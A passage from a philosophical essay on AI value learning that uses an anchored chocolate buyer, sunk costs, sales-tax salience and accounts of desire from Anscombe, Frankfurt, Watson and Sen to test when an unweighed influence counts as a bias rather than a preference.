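Let *q* be the quality of the wine and *y* its price. Leaving aside the cost to the buyer, the reward for choosing a bottle is R(*a*, *q*), where *a* is the choice. The buyer cannot see *q*, so they go by the average of R(*a*, *q*) over the qualities they would expect at price *y*. This average rises with the price even though the price does not appear in the reward function. An observer who assumed that the buyer values every listed factor would conclude that they like high prices, and a machine acting on that conclusion could try to please them by changing the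 price tag.

When a person treats something as evidence, it can even push their choice in the opposite direction from their feelings about it. A commenter on *Three anchorings* wondered whether people might pay more to a rude seller, reasoning that a shop that survives despite the rudeness must have great chocolate. Armstrong doubted that anyone would reason this way in an experiment, but a buyer who did would be paying extra because of the rudeness while disliking it.

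An observer can test for this by settling the question the evidence bears on. If the buyer tastes both wines and then stops caring about the price, the price was probably evidence. *Learning human preferences* makes a related assumption that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. On that assumption, an interest in price that disappears after a single taste looks like a belief. If someone stays fond of nuts whatever they learn about them, that fondness looks more like a preference.

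The tasting test can fail, however. *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs* (2023) explains many biases as responses to cues that are normally informative but that we consciously know are irrelevant in the situation at hand. In its model, only the pre-conscious part of the mind has access to how informative a cue usually is, so the cue still affects our judgement after we have consciously dismissed it. A buyer might therefore keep favouring the more expensive bottle after learning that somebody had shuffled the price tags. Another buyer might do the same because they want guests to see an expensive bottle on the table. Only the second buyer values the price, but the test does not distinguish between them.

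### Near-rationality

The step from 8 possibilities to 2 used a limited form of near-rationality, the assumption that people mostly do what serves their values. An observer cannot extend this assumption to every situation, because a buyer who was right all four times would have to value £1 more after one wheel and £3 more after the other, which the relevance assumption rules out.

A looser version is to assume that the buyer makes as few mistakes as possible. Under each of the 8 possibilities, the buyer makes one mistake in the wheel scene and none, one or two in the nut scene. The same two possibilities have the smallest total, one mistake. Their negatives have three each, so near-rationality removes them. It doesn't settle the choice between £1 and £3 after the wheel, because the buyer makes one mistake in that scene either way.

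Near-rationality does not exclude the zero reward. If everything is worth the same, every policy is optimal, so a perfectly rational agent with a zero reward could behave in any way. To exclude the zero reward, the observer needs a more specific planner. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this planner, an agent with a zero reward would be equally likely to offer £1 or £3, so it would have only one chance in 512 of making the same offer ten times running.

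Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested such assumptions on simulated agents with human-like faults, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, that moved around a grid containing good and bad locations. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and noted that this alone cannot rule out the negated reward. They then added one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the true rewards for some tasks. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer the agents' rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and under either added assumption the resulting loss outweighed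 the gain from learning.

The assumption misleads when people keep making the same mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that an observer may see a person repeatedly fail to choose an option and conclude that they do not want it. One of their simulated agents can set out for a distant restaurant and give in to a doughnut shop on the way. If this happens every day, an observer who assumes near-rationality will infer that the agent loves doughnuts. Evans and colleagues avoid the error by including false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards in their model. But Armstrong and Mindermann remark that the model's success is unsurprising, because it chooses among only six planners, none of them anti-rational.

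Real websites have a similar problem. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) cites an experiment that found "negative engagement", in which people clicked links because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treated these clicks as preferences would give people more of the same trouble. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who assumes a person is rational can end up with a worse estimate of that person's reward than before watching them. The same paper argues that an observer who models the person's errors correctly can learn more from them than from rational behaviour, because the way a person errs also depends on what they want.

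Assuming the wrong bias can also lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead blames a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine built to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

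### A neutral baseline

To choose between £1 and £3, the observer needs a neutral baseline, an offer that the wheel has not distorted. Armstrong's 2018 agent shows how hard it is to find one by guesswork. The agent offers ¾V(X) + ¼*n* for an object, where V(X) is its own valuation and *n* is a random number from 0 to 99. If the valuation is £20, the agent offers £20 only when *n* is 20. Setting *n* to zero, which might seem neutral, produces an offer of £15. Averaging the offers over all the possible numbers, which might seem to cancel the noise, gives about £27.38, over a third too much.

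The observer could leave out the number. That may well be the best option, but the formula does not define what the agent does without one, and a real shopper has usually just seen some price.

The buyer might be able to supply the baseline. Armstrong notes in his auction model that a buyer who knew about anchoring and could choose the announced number might pick the amount they would have bid anyway, to cancel the anchoring effect. That number is the correct baseline in the 2018 formula. The method depends on the buyer knowing their own valuation, knowing about the bias and wanting to be free of it. If the buyer picked the number for some other reason, the observer would get the wrong baseline, with no sign of the error.

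Armstrong and Mindermann meet the same difficulty when they try to define manipulation. They say that a machine overrides a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that function badly. But "badly" needs a baseline, and they find no natural zero or default. By this definition, a machine overrides a person's reward function even by failing to make them perfectly rational. Economists choose baselines by other rules, which require further judgements.

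### Regret

Armstrong has proposed several other normative assumptions that could supply what is missing, including that stated regret is accurate. Suppose the buyer offers £3 after the wheel stops at £100, and later says they wish they had offered £1. If the regret is accurate, £1 was the better offer. Under the relevance assumption, the same ranking holds in the other wheel situation, so one remark provides the missing bit. Remarks about the nut scene could also replace the assumption about competence. A buyer who says they are glad to have offered £3 for the nutty bar and £1 for the plain one does not have the reversed preferences.

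Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of someone in a spelling contest who is asked to spell "normative", gets the third letter wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot and looks at the floor. The outburst, as behaviour alone, is consistent with wanting to fail as well as wanting to succeed. It becomes evidence of what the speller wanted once the observer assumes that shame and regret are informative about values.

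But Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision ("Why didn't I stop to think?"), and only regret about a decision suggests that the person acted irrationally. A buyer may regret a sensible offer because the bar turned out to be stale. They may also voice regret they don't feel, perhaps to get a discount. And a machine that treated regret as bad in itself could reduce it by keeping people from finding out what they had missed. Armstrong and Mindermann say they would not want a machine that minimises regret or shame.

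### Stated answers

If remarks about regret are informative, the observer could also ask people directly what they value, such as what chocolate is worth to the buyer. Answers can cover situations that have never come up. But using them requires another assumption, that they are accurate at least under some conditions.

People lie, mislead and misjudge themselves, and *Normative assumptions* explains why machine learning does not easily filter this out. Training a system to detect unreliable answers requires people to label examples, and those labels are also human answers. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be wrong, and may also be wrong when they say that they were telling the truth. If other people do the labelling, the system learns to classify one group's biases according to another group's opinions. Armstrong asks whether anyone would accept the output of this procedure as the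 definition of human values. He thinks the procedure would have some use, but would probably fail hideously in extreme cases.

Asking people better questions may help. *Simple and composite partial preferences* suggests one-step hypotheticals, which are brief descriptions of a situation that lead someone to picture it and form a preference. These suit judgements like "this painting is better than that one". They work less well for questions such as whether ten firefighters should have gone into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there was a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Most people would have to reason their way to an answer, and an error at any step could change it.

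The people who set the conditions for answering may also influence the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be led to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model a learning algorithm assumes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains systems on people's judgements. A better fit would make the answers easier to interpret, but it would also mean that the designers had chosen how values turn into answers before anybody answered.

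What people say often conflicts with what they do. Netflix first based its recommendations on the ratings people gave to DVDs, but according to Gorman and Armstrong, it found what people actually watched more useful for its business. That usefulness is not much reason to think that what people watch is closer to their values. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that inferences from speech and from action should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. The observer would still have to write those rules. If the buyer insists that the wheel had no effect on them, the observer should presumably trust their offers, but if they insist that they want to eat less chocolate, perhaps the observer should trust their words.

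### Emotions and narratives

Consistency alone would not tell the observer what to write. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Nobody thinks this is irrational, because what people want to eat depends on the time of day. The post concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". A commenter made the same point about money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an inconsistent person steadily poorer. Someone who enjoyed the trades could rationally keep paying for them, just as people keep paying for a product they like.

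Under the relevance assumption, the modeller gives the observer a list of what doesn't matter. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests learning this from people's emotions and from narratives, the stories they tell about themselves and others. As in *Three anchorings*, he compares the effect of a random number, here heard in a quiet university room, with that of a seller's manners. In a third case, the seller's insults or compliments and the subject's response are broadcast to the whole world. The price might shift in all three cases, but Armstrong would call the shift a bias in the quiet room and perfectly rational in the broadcast, with the private insult somewhere in between. The quiet room is set up so that the subject has nothing at stake except the chocolate, whereas pride and humiliation are part of most people's stories about themselves.

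This gives a reason to dismiss the random number without examining how anyone's mind works, and it can conflict with the relevance assumption. If whoever models the insulted buyer lists only the question of what the bar is worth, the relevance assumption makes the lower offer a bias even when everyone is watching.

People's narratives about themselves also simplify their preferences. Armstrong observes that people tend to describe themselves as having a few complex emotions and preferences instead of many small ones, and to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. They would probably dismiss a sincere, lifelong fondness for prices ending in seven in the same way. The narratives are also vague and inconsistent, and Armstrong expects that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

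He would nevertheless first teach a machine to recognise the main emotions and narratives, then let it learn from people's answers, using those categories to interpret what they say. He accepts that this still depends on people answering questions, since people label the emotions. He suspects it would fail less badly than letting the machine invent its own categories, but he offers no experiment to support this.

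These assumptions would not complete the list either. Gorman and Armstrong add preferences about preferences, such as the view that moral values should outweigh tastes, and rules for extending values to situations nobody has faced before. They think writing out every such assumption by hand would be prohibitively complex. They propose instead treating value learning as at least partly supervised, with people supplying some normative assumptions as they supply labelled examples to other learning systems.

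## Why count an influence the agent never weighed as a bias?

Behaviour cannot confirm the relevance assumption, so anyone who adopts it needs another reason. Two arguments come from Armstrong's other posts about anchoring. A third comes from philosophers who asked which of a person's motives are really the person's own.

### Agents that treat the anchor as interference

The sequel to *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* returns to the agent whose offers shift with a random number. To plan ahead, the agent has to predict its own later choices, so Armstrong gives it a model of itself that leaves out the number. An agent that values a keyboard at £20 might therefore expect to offer £20, then offer £35 because the number was 80.

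The prediction is wrong, but Armstrong thinks it could still describe the agent's values correctly. He proposes defining the agent's reward function as the one the agent models itself as having. This would settle more than the relevance assumption does, because a self-model that predicts £20 also gives the undistorted price, which an observer of the chocolate buyer could not find.

A mistaken prediction is weak evidence of values, though. Someone packing for a holiday may expect to read Proust and then happily read thrillers for two weeks, but we wouldn't call reading the thrillers a bias. The agent may have left the number out of its self-model only because it never noticed the effect.

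Armstrong's second version is more convincing. In it, the agent can also stop its later self from seeing the number. It does so whenever it knows about the number's effect, and otherwise lets things proceed as normal. A human equivalent would be a shopper who has read about anchoring and covers the "was £100" sticker before deciding what to pay. Because the uninformed agent does nothing to preserve the number's influence, an observer can side with the informed agent without overruling the uninformed one.

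This version also exposes a problem with the pass-through condition, because the agent has to represent the number in order to block it. Suppose a chocolate buyer cannot avoid seeing the wheel stop at £100, and the buyer's modeller passes that number to the assessor so that the assessor can correct for it. The wheel is now on the modeller's list, so the relevance assumption, read literally, no longer keeps it out of the reward function, even though the buyer is trying to resist its influence. The condition should depend on whether the agent represents a factor *as a reason* to pay more or less, not merely on whether the agent represents it.

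Blocking an influence also doesn't prove that the person doesn't care about it. Someone may throw away a charity's envelope unopened because they know the photographs inside would make them give £50. They block the photographs just as the agent blocks the number, but the photographs might appeal to a compassion that is as much theirs as their thrift. We can tell the cases apart only by asking what would happen if they opened the envelope. They would probably weigh the children's need as a reason to give, whereas the shopper who sees the sticker doesn't weigh the £100 as a reason to pay more.

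A commenter on the post raised a different difficulty, that people change their minds about their own drives. The commenter imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and wavers over whether the drug serves what they want, all things considered. Introspection, argument or brain scans could change the philosopher's opinion even if the experience of taking heroin stayed the same. One could use the opinion the philosopher would reach after thinking for a very long time, but they might never settle on one, or there might be no fact of the matter. Armstrong agreed that changing opinions were a major issue. He thought whether some drives are values or biases is "fundamentally indeterminate in principle", though people can make good judgements in practice.

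That reply is a substantial concession. If the reward function is whatever the philosopher's current self-model contains, it changes whenever the philosopher's mind does, and a machine that could influence the philosopher's reflections could influence the values it was supposed to learn. The objection is less of a problem for the relevance assumption, because the philosopher weighs heroin constantly, so the assumption doesn't exclude it and leaves its status open. The objection would seriously weaken the assumption only if people also wavered over influences they had not weighed. Few shoppers who discovered that a wheel had raised their offer would decide, on reflection, that it should have.

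A weaker form of the argument from self-models therefore survives. An influence that a person doesn't weigh is often one they would resist if they knew about it, and their resistance is a reason to call it a bias. But an influence's absence from the modeller's list is then only fallible evidence that the person would reject it.

### What people agree about

Armstrong's other argument starts from the cases in *Three anchorings*, where the price of chocolate shifts with the last two digits of the buyer's social security number, the seller's rudeness or the taste. He expects almost everyone to call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of taste a preference, but to disagree about the rude seller. He takes such widespread agreement to mean that people have similar internal models of one another.

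In the rude seller case, bad manners don't make the chocolate taste worse but, as a commenter suggested, they can reasonably affect where someone wants to buy it. The case doesn't specify how the rudeness lowers the price. One buyer may think "I'm not rewarding that" and cut their offer on purpose. Another may leave the conversation in a bad mood and find the chocolates less tempting, without connecting the two. The relevance assumption keeps rudeness out of the second buyer's reward function but not the first's. If people judge by something like this assumption, we should expect them to disagree about the case, because they aren't told which buyer they are judging.

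Agreement alone shows only that people share a way of judging. To connect their judgements with the truth, Armstrong needs the assumption from *Humans interpreting humans* that one human's model of another is informative. Only the nut-listing agent counts as human by that standard, so the assumption gives an observer no reason to overrule the odd priorities of its reversed twin. The assumption is more useful with real shoppers, whose internal workings are hidden, because an observer who knows what people generally take into account can guess what a shopper's modeller would list.

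Armstrong (2018), in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, gives human judgement an even larger role. He describes regret, stated values and people's stories about themselves as different ways to reach the internal models with which people assess a situation. These models usually come in fragments, passing thoughts such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them", which can contradict one another. Observers need such models even to decide when to believe people. We use our own when we expect more honesty from a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer than from an insecure employee on a stage in front of the whole office.

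Armstrong's evolutionary explanation of the agreement weakens it as evidence. If people share the machinery they judge with, any flaw in it would affect them all, so their judgements are not independent. A commenter on *Humans interpreting humans* also suggested that what people regard as their goals might be mere signals. The agreement could still be "informative", but an observer of human values would need to know where human judgement goes wrong, just as someone reading a clock that is an hour slow needs to know that it is slow.

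Judgements also vary between cultures and between people, and the order of the questions might matter too. People who hear about the rude seller straight after the social security digits may see his rudeness as another irrelevant influence, while people who have just heard about the delicious chocolates may see another preference. Dismissing this effect as a bias because people never weighed the order of the questions would be circular, since it would use the relevance assumption to defend the evidence for that assumption. If Armstrong is right about how people would answer, the judgements about the digits and the taste don't need this defence, so variation limits the argument to clear cases but doesn't defeat it.

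A more serious problem is that people may agree that the digits' influence is a bias for a reason unrelated to weighing. Suppose a buyer says, in earnest, that they are offering £3 because a wheel stopped at £100, though they don't think the wheel reveals anything about the chocolate. Under the relevance assumption, the wheel could then be one of their values. Yet most people would probably find this buyer more irrational than one who was swayed by the wheel without noticing.

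Their verdict seems to depend on what they think people care about, which fits the claim in *Normative assumptions* that rationality is mostly a theory of what doesn't matter. Armstrong can reply that the candid buyer isn't much like a human. If so, the agreement supports the belief that random numbers don't matter to people, but it gives little support to a rule about how influences reach a decision, even though both lead to the same verdict on ordinary buyers.

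### When a tendency is not a want

The philosophical argument concerns how an influence reaches a decision. Warren Quinn, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off, but not to hear music or the news or for any other purpose. Quinn denied that such a state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. On his view, a tendency to do something does not by itself make it worth doing.

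The claim that the chocolate buyer likes naming prices near recent numbers looks similarly empty, because it just describes a regularity in the buyer's behaviour with the word "likes" added. The greedy decomposition does the same for everything a person does, by assigning them a reward for doing exactly that.

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, looked for what is missing in such cases. When someone acts for a reason, we can keep asking why they want what they are after, but only up to a point. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains her view with a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow because a farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with. Anscombe called a final answer of this kind a desirability characterisation, because it shows what the person sees in the thing. "It's pleasant" and "it's healthy" are others,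 and neither reduces to the other. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, points out that people who say they are queueing for a roller coaster because it is fun have explained why they are there, but one can still ask what kind of fun it is.

If a chocolate buyer explains their £3 offer by saying "it has nuts, and I enjoy nuts", we don't need to ask what is good about that. If they say "the wheel stopped at £100", the question still makes sense, and an ordinary buyer has no answer. But a buyer who found it amusing to let a wheel set their prices could say so, and we would understand them, so Anscombe's test doesn't rule out the wheel in every case.

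Anscombe's theory also applies to the buyer who never mentions the wheel. She held that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Millgram illustrates this with a cook who chops vegetables on a board without realising there is soap on it. The cook means to chop the vegetables but, with the same movements, unintentionally gets soap in the salad. Likewise, the buyer intentionally offers £3 but does not intentionally offer a sum close to the number on the wheel. This is probably the best philosophical support for the relevance assumption, because it depends on how the buyer understands their own action and doesn't require a prior opinion about wheels.

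Gosling thought that Anscombe asked too much of people who act for reasons. He imagined himself on holiday, looking for a restaurant in a small town because he wanted breakfast. If asked what was good about breakfast, he might agree that he enjoys it and that it keeps him going through the morning. But he had never thought of either point before, so neither was his reason. He simply always has breakfast. Gosling found it somewhat plausible to reply that such a search is a poor example of reasoning, but he doubted that it showed any defect in the person.

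His objection to Anscombe is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the relevance assumption. The traveller is looking for breakfast, so breakfast is on his modeller's list, and the assumption doesn't require the traveller to have a theory of why breakfast is good.

Another of Gosling's examples poses a bigger problem. Someone stretches up on tiptoe to see whether they can reach a spot on the wall, and the stretch gives them a pleasant tingle. They didn't expect the tingle, so it was not why they stretched, but they may still value it. Anscombe's account identifies a person's reasons for acting, while the relevance assumption is about what the person values, and she gives no argument for moving from one to the other.

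Some theories of desire reject the demand for intelligibility. In *General Theory of Value*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry held that anything in which someone takes an interest has value for that reason alone, and he counted all seeking and avoiding as interest. On this view, Quinn's character wants radios to be on, even if other people can't see the appeal. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, rejects Perry's view but gives an example that supports it. He says that to people who have never craved tobacco, hardly anything is more incomprehensible than ending a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. If a want had to make sense to people who don't share it, we might have to conclude that smokers don't want cigarettes.

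The relevance assumption doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled, because the anchored buyer has even less of a want than Quinn's character. A disposition to *get* something leads a person to take steps towards it. Quinn's character will cross a room to reach the switch, and would presumably plug the radio in first. The ordinary anchored buyer takes no steps to bring their offer close to the number. They don't ask to see the wheel again, and they wouldn't feel cheated on learning that they had misread it. A philosopher who thinks that desires are dispositions can therefore accept that Quinn's character wants to turn on radios but deny that the buyer wants an offer close to the number. Behaviour still doesn't prove what someone wants, because an observer who looks for such steps must assume that people are fairly efficient at pursuing what they want. But the contrast shows that the relevance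 assumption is compatible with more than one theory of desire.

### Motives that people disown

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) asked how a person can have a desire and yet say that it is not really theirs. He answered that people have desires about their desires. In particular, they can want a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act, which he called a second-order volition.

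Frankfurt described two drug addicts with the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Because he has taken sides, he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Armstrong's agent that blocks the number resembles the unwilling addict, because it wants its own valuation, and not the number, to determine what it pays.

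But the desires a person disowns differ from the influences they never weigh. The unwilling addict may think about the drug all day. A buyer who doesn't know that the wheel affects them has not taken sides against it, so with respect to the wheel they are closer to the wanton. The relevance assumption follows from Frankfurt's theory only if we add that the buyer *would* side against the wheel if they knew. Frankfurt also observes that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without any forethought. Their kindness might never pass along a decision channel, but it would be perverse to call it a bias for that reason.

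Watson doubted that second-order volitions could settle which desires are a person's own, as Frankfurt claimed. He argued that they are just more desires, and that a person might not care which of them wins. Frankfurt's answer was that a decisive commitment to one desire leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this either cut off the series of higher-order desires arbitrarily or showed that commitment mattered, rather than the ranking of desires into orders.

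Watson preferred to distinguish between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. When he ranks his options, he gives the injury no positive value at all, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. The distinction depends on where a want comes from and what role it plays, not on what is wanted. It therefore suits the chocolate scenes, where the influences have identical effects on the price and differ only in how they produce them. Watson also describes desires that colour a person's judgement, so that the object seems worth having only while the desire lasts, and the person later regrets having been influenced. A number on a wheel is not a desire, but it may distort the buyer's sense of what chocolate is worth in much the same way.

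Anyone who uses a theory of this kind risks believing people too readily when they disown a motive. Watson mentions a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. On Watson's account, the man desires sex but does not value it. Many readers would reply that the desires are his own and that his condemnation of them comes from his upbringing. Watson can partly answer this, because he also denies that attitudes which rest only on upbringing are values. For instance, someone may remain averse to divorce after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends they would put forward in a cool moment, free of self-deception. But somebody has to decide which moments those are, and Frankfurt allows that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily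 as about any others.

Prejudice is a practical case of the same problem. In *What are biases anyway*, Armstrong lists it as a bias, an instinctive reaction that people often don't endorse and would like to be rid of, but he notes that it has the same formal type as a preference. Suppose a landlord sincerely believes that he chooses tenants by income and references, yet he keeps rejecting applicants with foreign names. He would call this a bias if someone showed him the figures, but that might be too lenient, because he may in fact prefer tenants without foreign names.

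One advantage of the relevance assumption over rules that rely on what people say about themselves is that its verdict depends on what the landlord's modeller passes on, whatever he says or believes. If he weighs the names and hides this from himself, the assumption does not class their influence as a bias, and the names may belong among his values. If the names only make the references seem less impressive, the assumption treats their influence as a bias. A critic can answer that the references seem less impressive because he dislikes foreigners, and that this dislike is one of the things he cares about. The assumption has no good defence against this objection, because some people keep a factor off the list of things they weigh precisely because they care about it and would rather not know that they do.

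## When does the assumption give the wrong answer?

People sometimes fail to weigh a factor because they are hiding a motive from themselves, but more often because they don't know about the factor or aren't thinking about it. The relevance assumption can then exclude things they care about. It also fails to exclude many errors, because a person can weigh a factor carefully and still be wrong to weigh it.

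### Poison and sales tax

Suppose a cook has poisoned a diner's soup without the diner knowing. A modeller lists the flavour and the price as things the diner weighs, but not the poison. The assumption then makes the poison irrelevant to the diner's reward function, which wrongly implies that the diner loses nothing by eating it.

A defender could reply that the assumption covers only factors that affect the choice, which excludes undetectable poison. But the assumption would still give the wrong answer if the poison had a faint smell that put the diner off without their noticing, so that they left half the soup. The poison would then affect the choice without going through the decision channel, as the wheel does. The assumption would class this influence as a bias, and a machine that corrected for it would encourage the diner to finish the soup.

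A better reply is that poison matters to the diner only because it causes illness. If we hold the diner's health fixed while varying the poison, the assumption implies only that poison that harms nobody doesn't matter, which is true. However, this reply works only if health is on the diner's list, and people ordering soup seldom think about their health. An observer could look for health on the lists the diner makes in other decisions, such as whether to see a doctor, but would then need a rule for combining the lists. *Anchoring vs Taste* has no such rule, because its agent only prices chocolate.

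Sales tax is a real case of the same kind. Most American shops leave it off the price tag and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take it into account. For three weeks in early 2006, in a Californian supermarket where the tax was 7.375 per cent, they added a second tag to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants, showing the price with and without tax. What shoppers paid didn't change, so if they had already been allowing for the tax, sales should have stayed the same.

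The researchers compared the tagged products with other toiletries in the same aisles and with toiletries in two similar stores in nearby cities. In the test store, average weekly sales per category fell by 1.30 units for the tagged products and rose by 0.84 for the untagged ones. In the other stores, sales of the two groups changed by almost the same amount. After adjusting for this, Chetty and colleagues estimated that the tags cut sales by 2.2 units out of 29, or 7.6 per cent, and that a price rise as large as the tax would have cut them by nearly 12 per cent. Shoppers therefore seem to react to the tax only about a third as strongly as to a price.

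The shop result is suggestive but not conclusive. The sight of 750 new labels may have put some people off buying. When the researchers repeated their calculation for thousands of imaginary interventions, using other weeks, stores and products, about 7 per cent showed a fall in quantity sold at least as large. Their data on beer are more persuasive. Between 1970 and 2003, beer consumption fell by about 0.87 per cent when a tax included in the shelf price raised the cost by 1 per cent, but by only 0.20 per cent when a tax added at the till raised it by the same amount.

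The explanation seems to be that customers knew about the tax but didn't think about it while shopping. Of 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket entrance, three-quarters knew the tax rate within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew whether seven out of eight products were taxable.

A buyer who overlooks a tax still pays it, and also buys more than they would want at the full price. Chetty and colleagues give the example of someone who spends $1,000 on a good and ignores a 10 per cent tax. If a 10 per cent price rise would have made this person buy 10 per cent less, they have bought about $100 worth too much. The first of the extra items is worth roughly its full price to them, and the last is worth 10 per cent less. The average shortfall is 5 per cent, so the mistake costs about $5, on top of the tax. Avoiding the arithmetic may be worth $5 to the buyer, but they still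 have less money left for everything else.

The extra tags went up on 22 February. Taken literally, the relevance assumption excludes the tax from an inattentive shopper's values on 21 February but not the next day, even though nobody started caring more about money overnight. The defender can again reply that the shopper has listed the price all along and that the tax is just part of the price. But the shopper listed the shelf price, and the list gives the observer no grounds for replacing it with the total.

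### Habits and unnoticed tastes

Railton (1986) observes in *Moral realism* that when we don't enjoy people's company, we may unconsciously make them not enjoy ours. For example, an office worker might grow curt with a dull colleague until the colleague stops suggesting lunch. The worker never weighed the colleague's dullness, and might be ashamed to, but avoids many lunches they would have disliked. It would be premature to call this habit a bias, because it gets the worker something they want.

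Tastes can work the same way. Someone has bought the same chocolate for twenty years and gives its good value as the reason. The chocolate also contains a little salt, which they have never noticed. When the manufacturer removes the salt, they enjoy the chocolate less and gradually switch to another brand without knowing why. Since their modeller never listed the salt, the relevance assumption treats its influence as a bias, like that of the wheel.

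Salt makes the chocolate nicer to eat and the wheel doesn't, but this difference appears after the choice, when the person eats the chocolate, so an observer of the decision channel would miss it. The difference isn't always clear either, since experiments suggest that a high price can itself make wine more enjoyable.

### Errors that people have weighed

A woman has paid £60 for a concert ticket that she can't return or resell. On the night, it is snowing and she has a cold. She would stay at home if the ticket had been a gift, but she thinks "I've paid £60" and goes. The money is gone whatever she does, so if the concert is worth G to her and the evening at home is worth H, she is choosing between G − 60 and H − 60, and the £60 cancels out. Economists call such a payment a sunk cost, and most people who follow the subtraction agree that it should make no difference. But the woman's modeller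 sent the £60 along the decision channel, so the relevance assumption doesn't exclude it from her values.

Strictly speaking, this is not a wrong answer, because a listed factor need not be a value. But the competence assumption that helped with the chocolate buyer is harmful here. Under that assumption, she does what she values more whenever she has weighed the factor that varies, so she must value a concert she has paid for above an evening at home, and an evening at home above the same concert for free. A machine using this assumption might infer that charging her for the ticket had made the concert more worth attending.

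She might really have such a value. Some people hate waste or want to finish whatever they start, and for them the trip through the snow is not a mistake. The £60 influences her through the same channel whether she has this value or is biased. The observer could show her the subtraction and see whether she is relieved to stay at home or goes anyway because the waste still bothers her. Her beliefs about the world are already true, so correcting them would not help. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up five times, by contrast, is wrong about how the roulette wheel works.

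Prejudice that a person openly weighs is a weaker counterexample to the relevance assumption than it seems. Suppose a landlord says that he prefers tenants of his own nationality and accepts a lower rent to get them. If he believes that foreigners damage flats, he is treating nationality as evidence, and the facts could change his mind. If he simply dislikes foreigners, the assumption keeps this dislike as a possible value, which is arguably correct. People who call him biased usually mean that he treats others unfairly, not that he is mistaken about what he wants. A machine would still have a good reason to refuse to help him, because of the interests of the tenants he turns away.

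Craving is harder to classify. A smoker who has promised to quit thinks about cigarettes all afternoon, weighs the pleasure against the promise, and lights one. The pleasure is on the list of things the smoker weighs, but withdrawal may also make the cigarette seem better than it will be. If withdrawal affects the assessor directly, without appearing on the list, the relevance assumption can treat its effect as a bias and still leave the pleasure among the smoker's possible values, which seems sensible. But a more self-aware smoker thinks "I'm desperate for one" and counts the craving as a reason to smoke. The craving is now on the list, so the assumption no longer excludes it from the smoker's values. Oddly, smokers who understand their craving better then have a weaker claim to call it a bias.

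### The last apple

Some factors look as irrelevant as the wheel but matter because of what they mean. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who takes nothing from a basket holding one apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds two. Under the usual conditions for consistent choice, if she prefers nothing to an apple, adding a second apple should not change that. But she declined the single apple out of politeness, because it was the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about rationality 25 years later.

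Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that economists can account for the guest's choices by adding her norm to the standard theory. They represent a norm as a set of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the person must not choose from it. The person's choice then has to be at least as good as every permitted option, rather than every option on the menu. When one apple is left, the guest is only permitted to take nothing, so her choice doesn't suggest that she dislikes apples. When there are two, she takes an apple although she could take nothing, so she prefers the apple.

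This method works for any norm, however strange. An analyst could explain the anchored chocolate buyer's behaviour by a norm against offering £3 after a wheel has stopped at £0.01. Someone still has to find out which norms the person follows.

The relevance assumption can help here if the guest thinks "that's the last one", because the number of apples is then something she considers and may be something she values. An observer who dismissed the number because it doesn't affect the taste of an apple would overlook her manners. But people who have learned good manners most thoroughly often pass over the last apple, or the largest slice of cake, without thinking about it, so the assumption classifies their politeness as a bias.

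In another of Sen's examples, as Bossert and Suzumura report it, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The offer of cocaine is evidence about the host, so it changes what having tea there would be like. The number of apples changes what the guest would be doing by taking one, but it isn't evidence about anything. Both factors would be on the person's list, but the list doesn't show this difference.

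### Frames that people respond to knowingly

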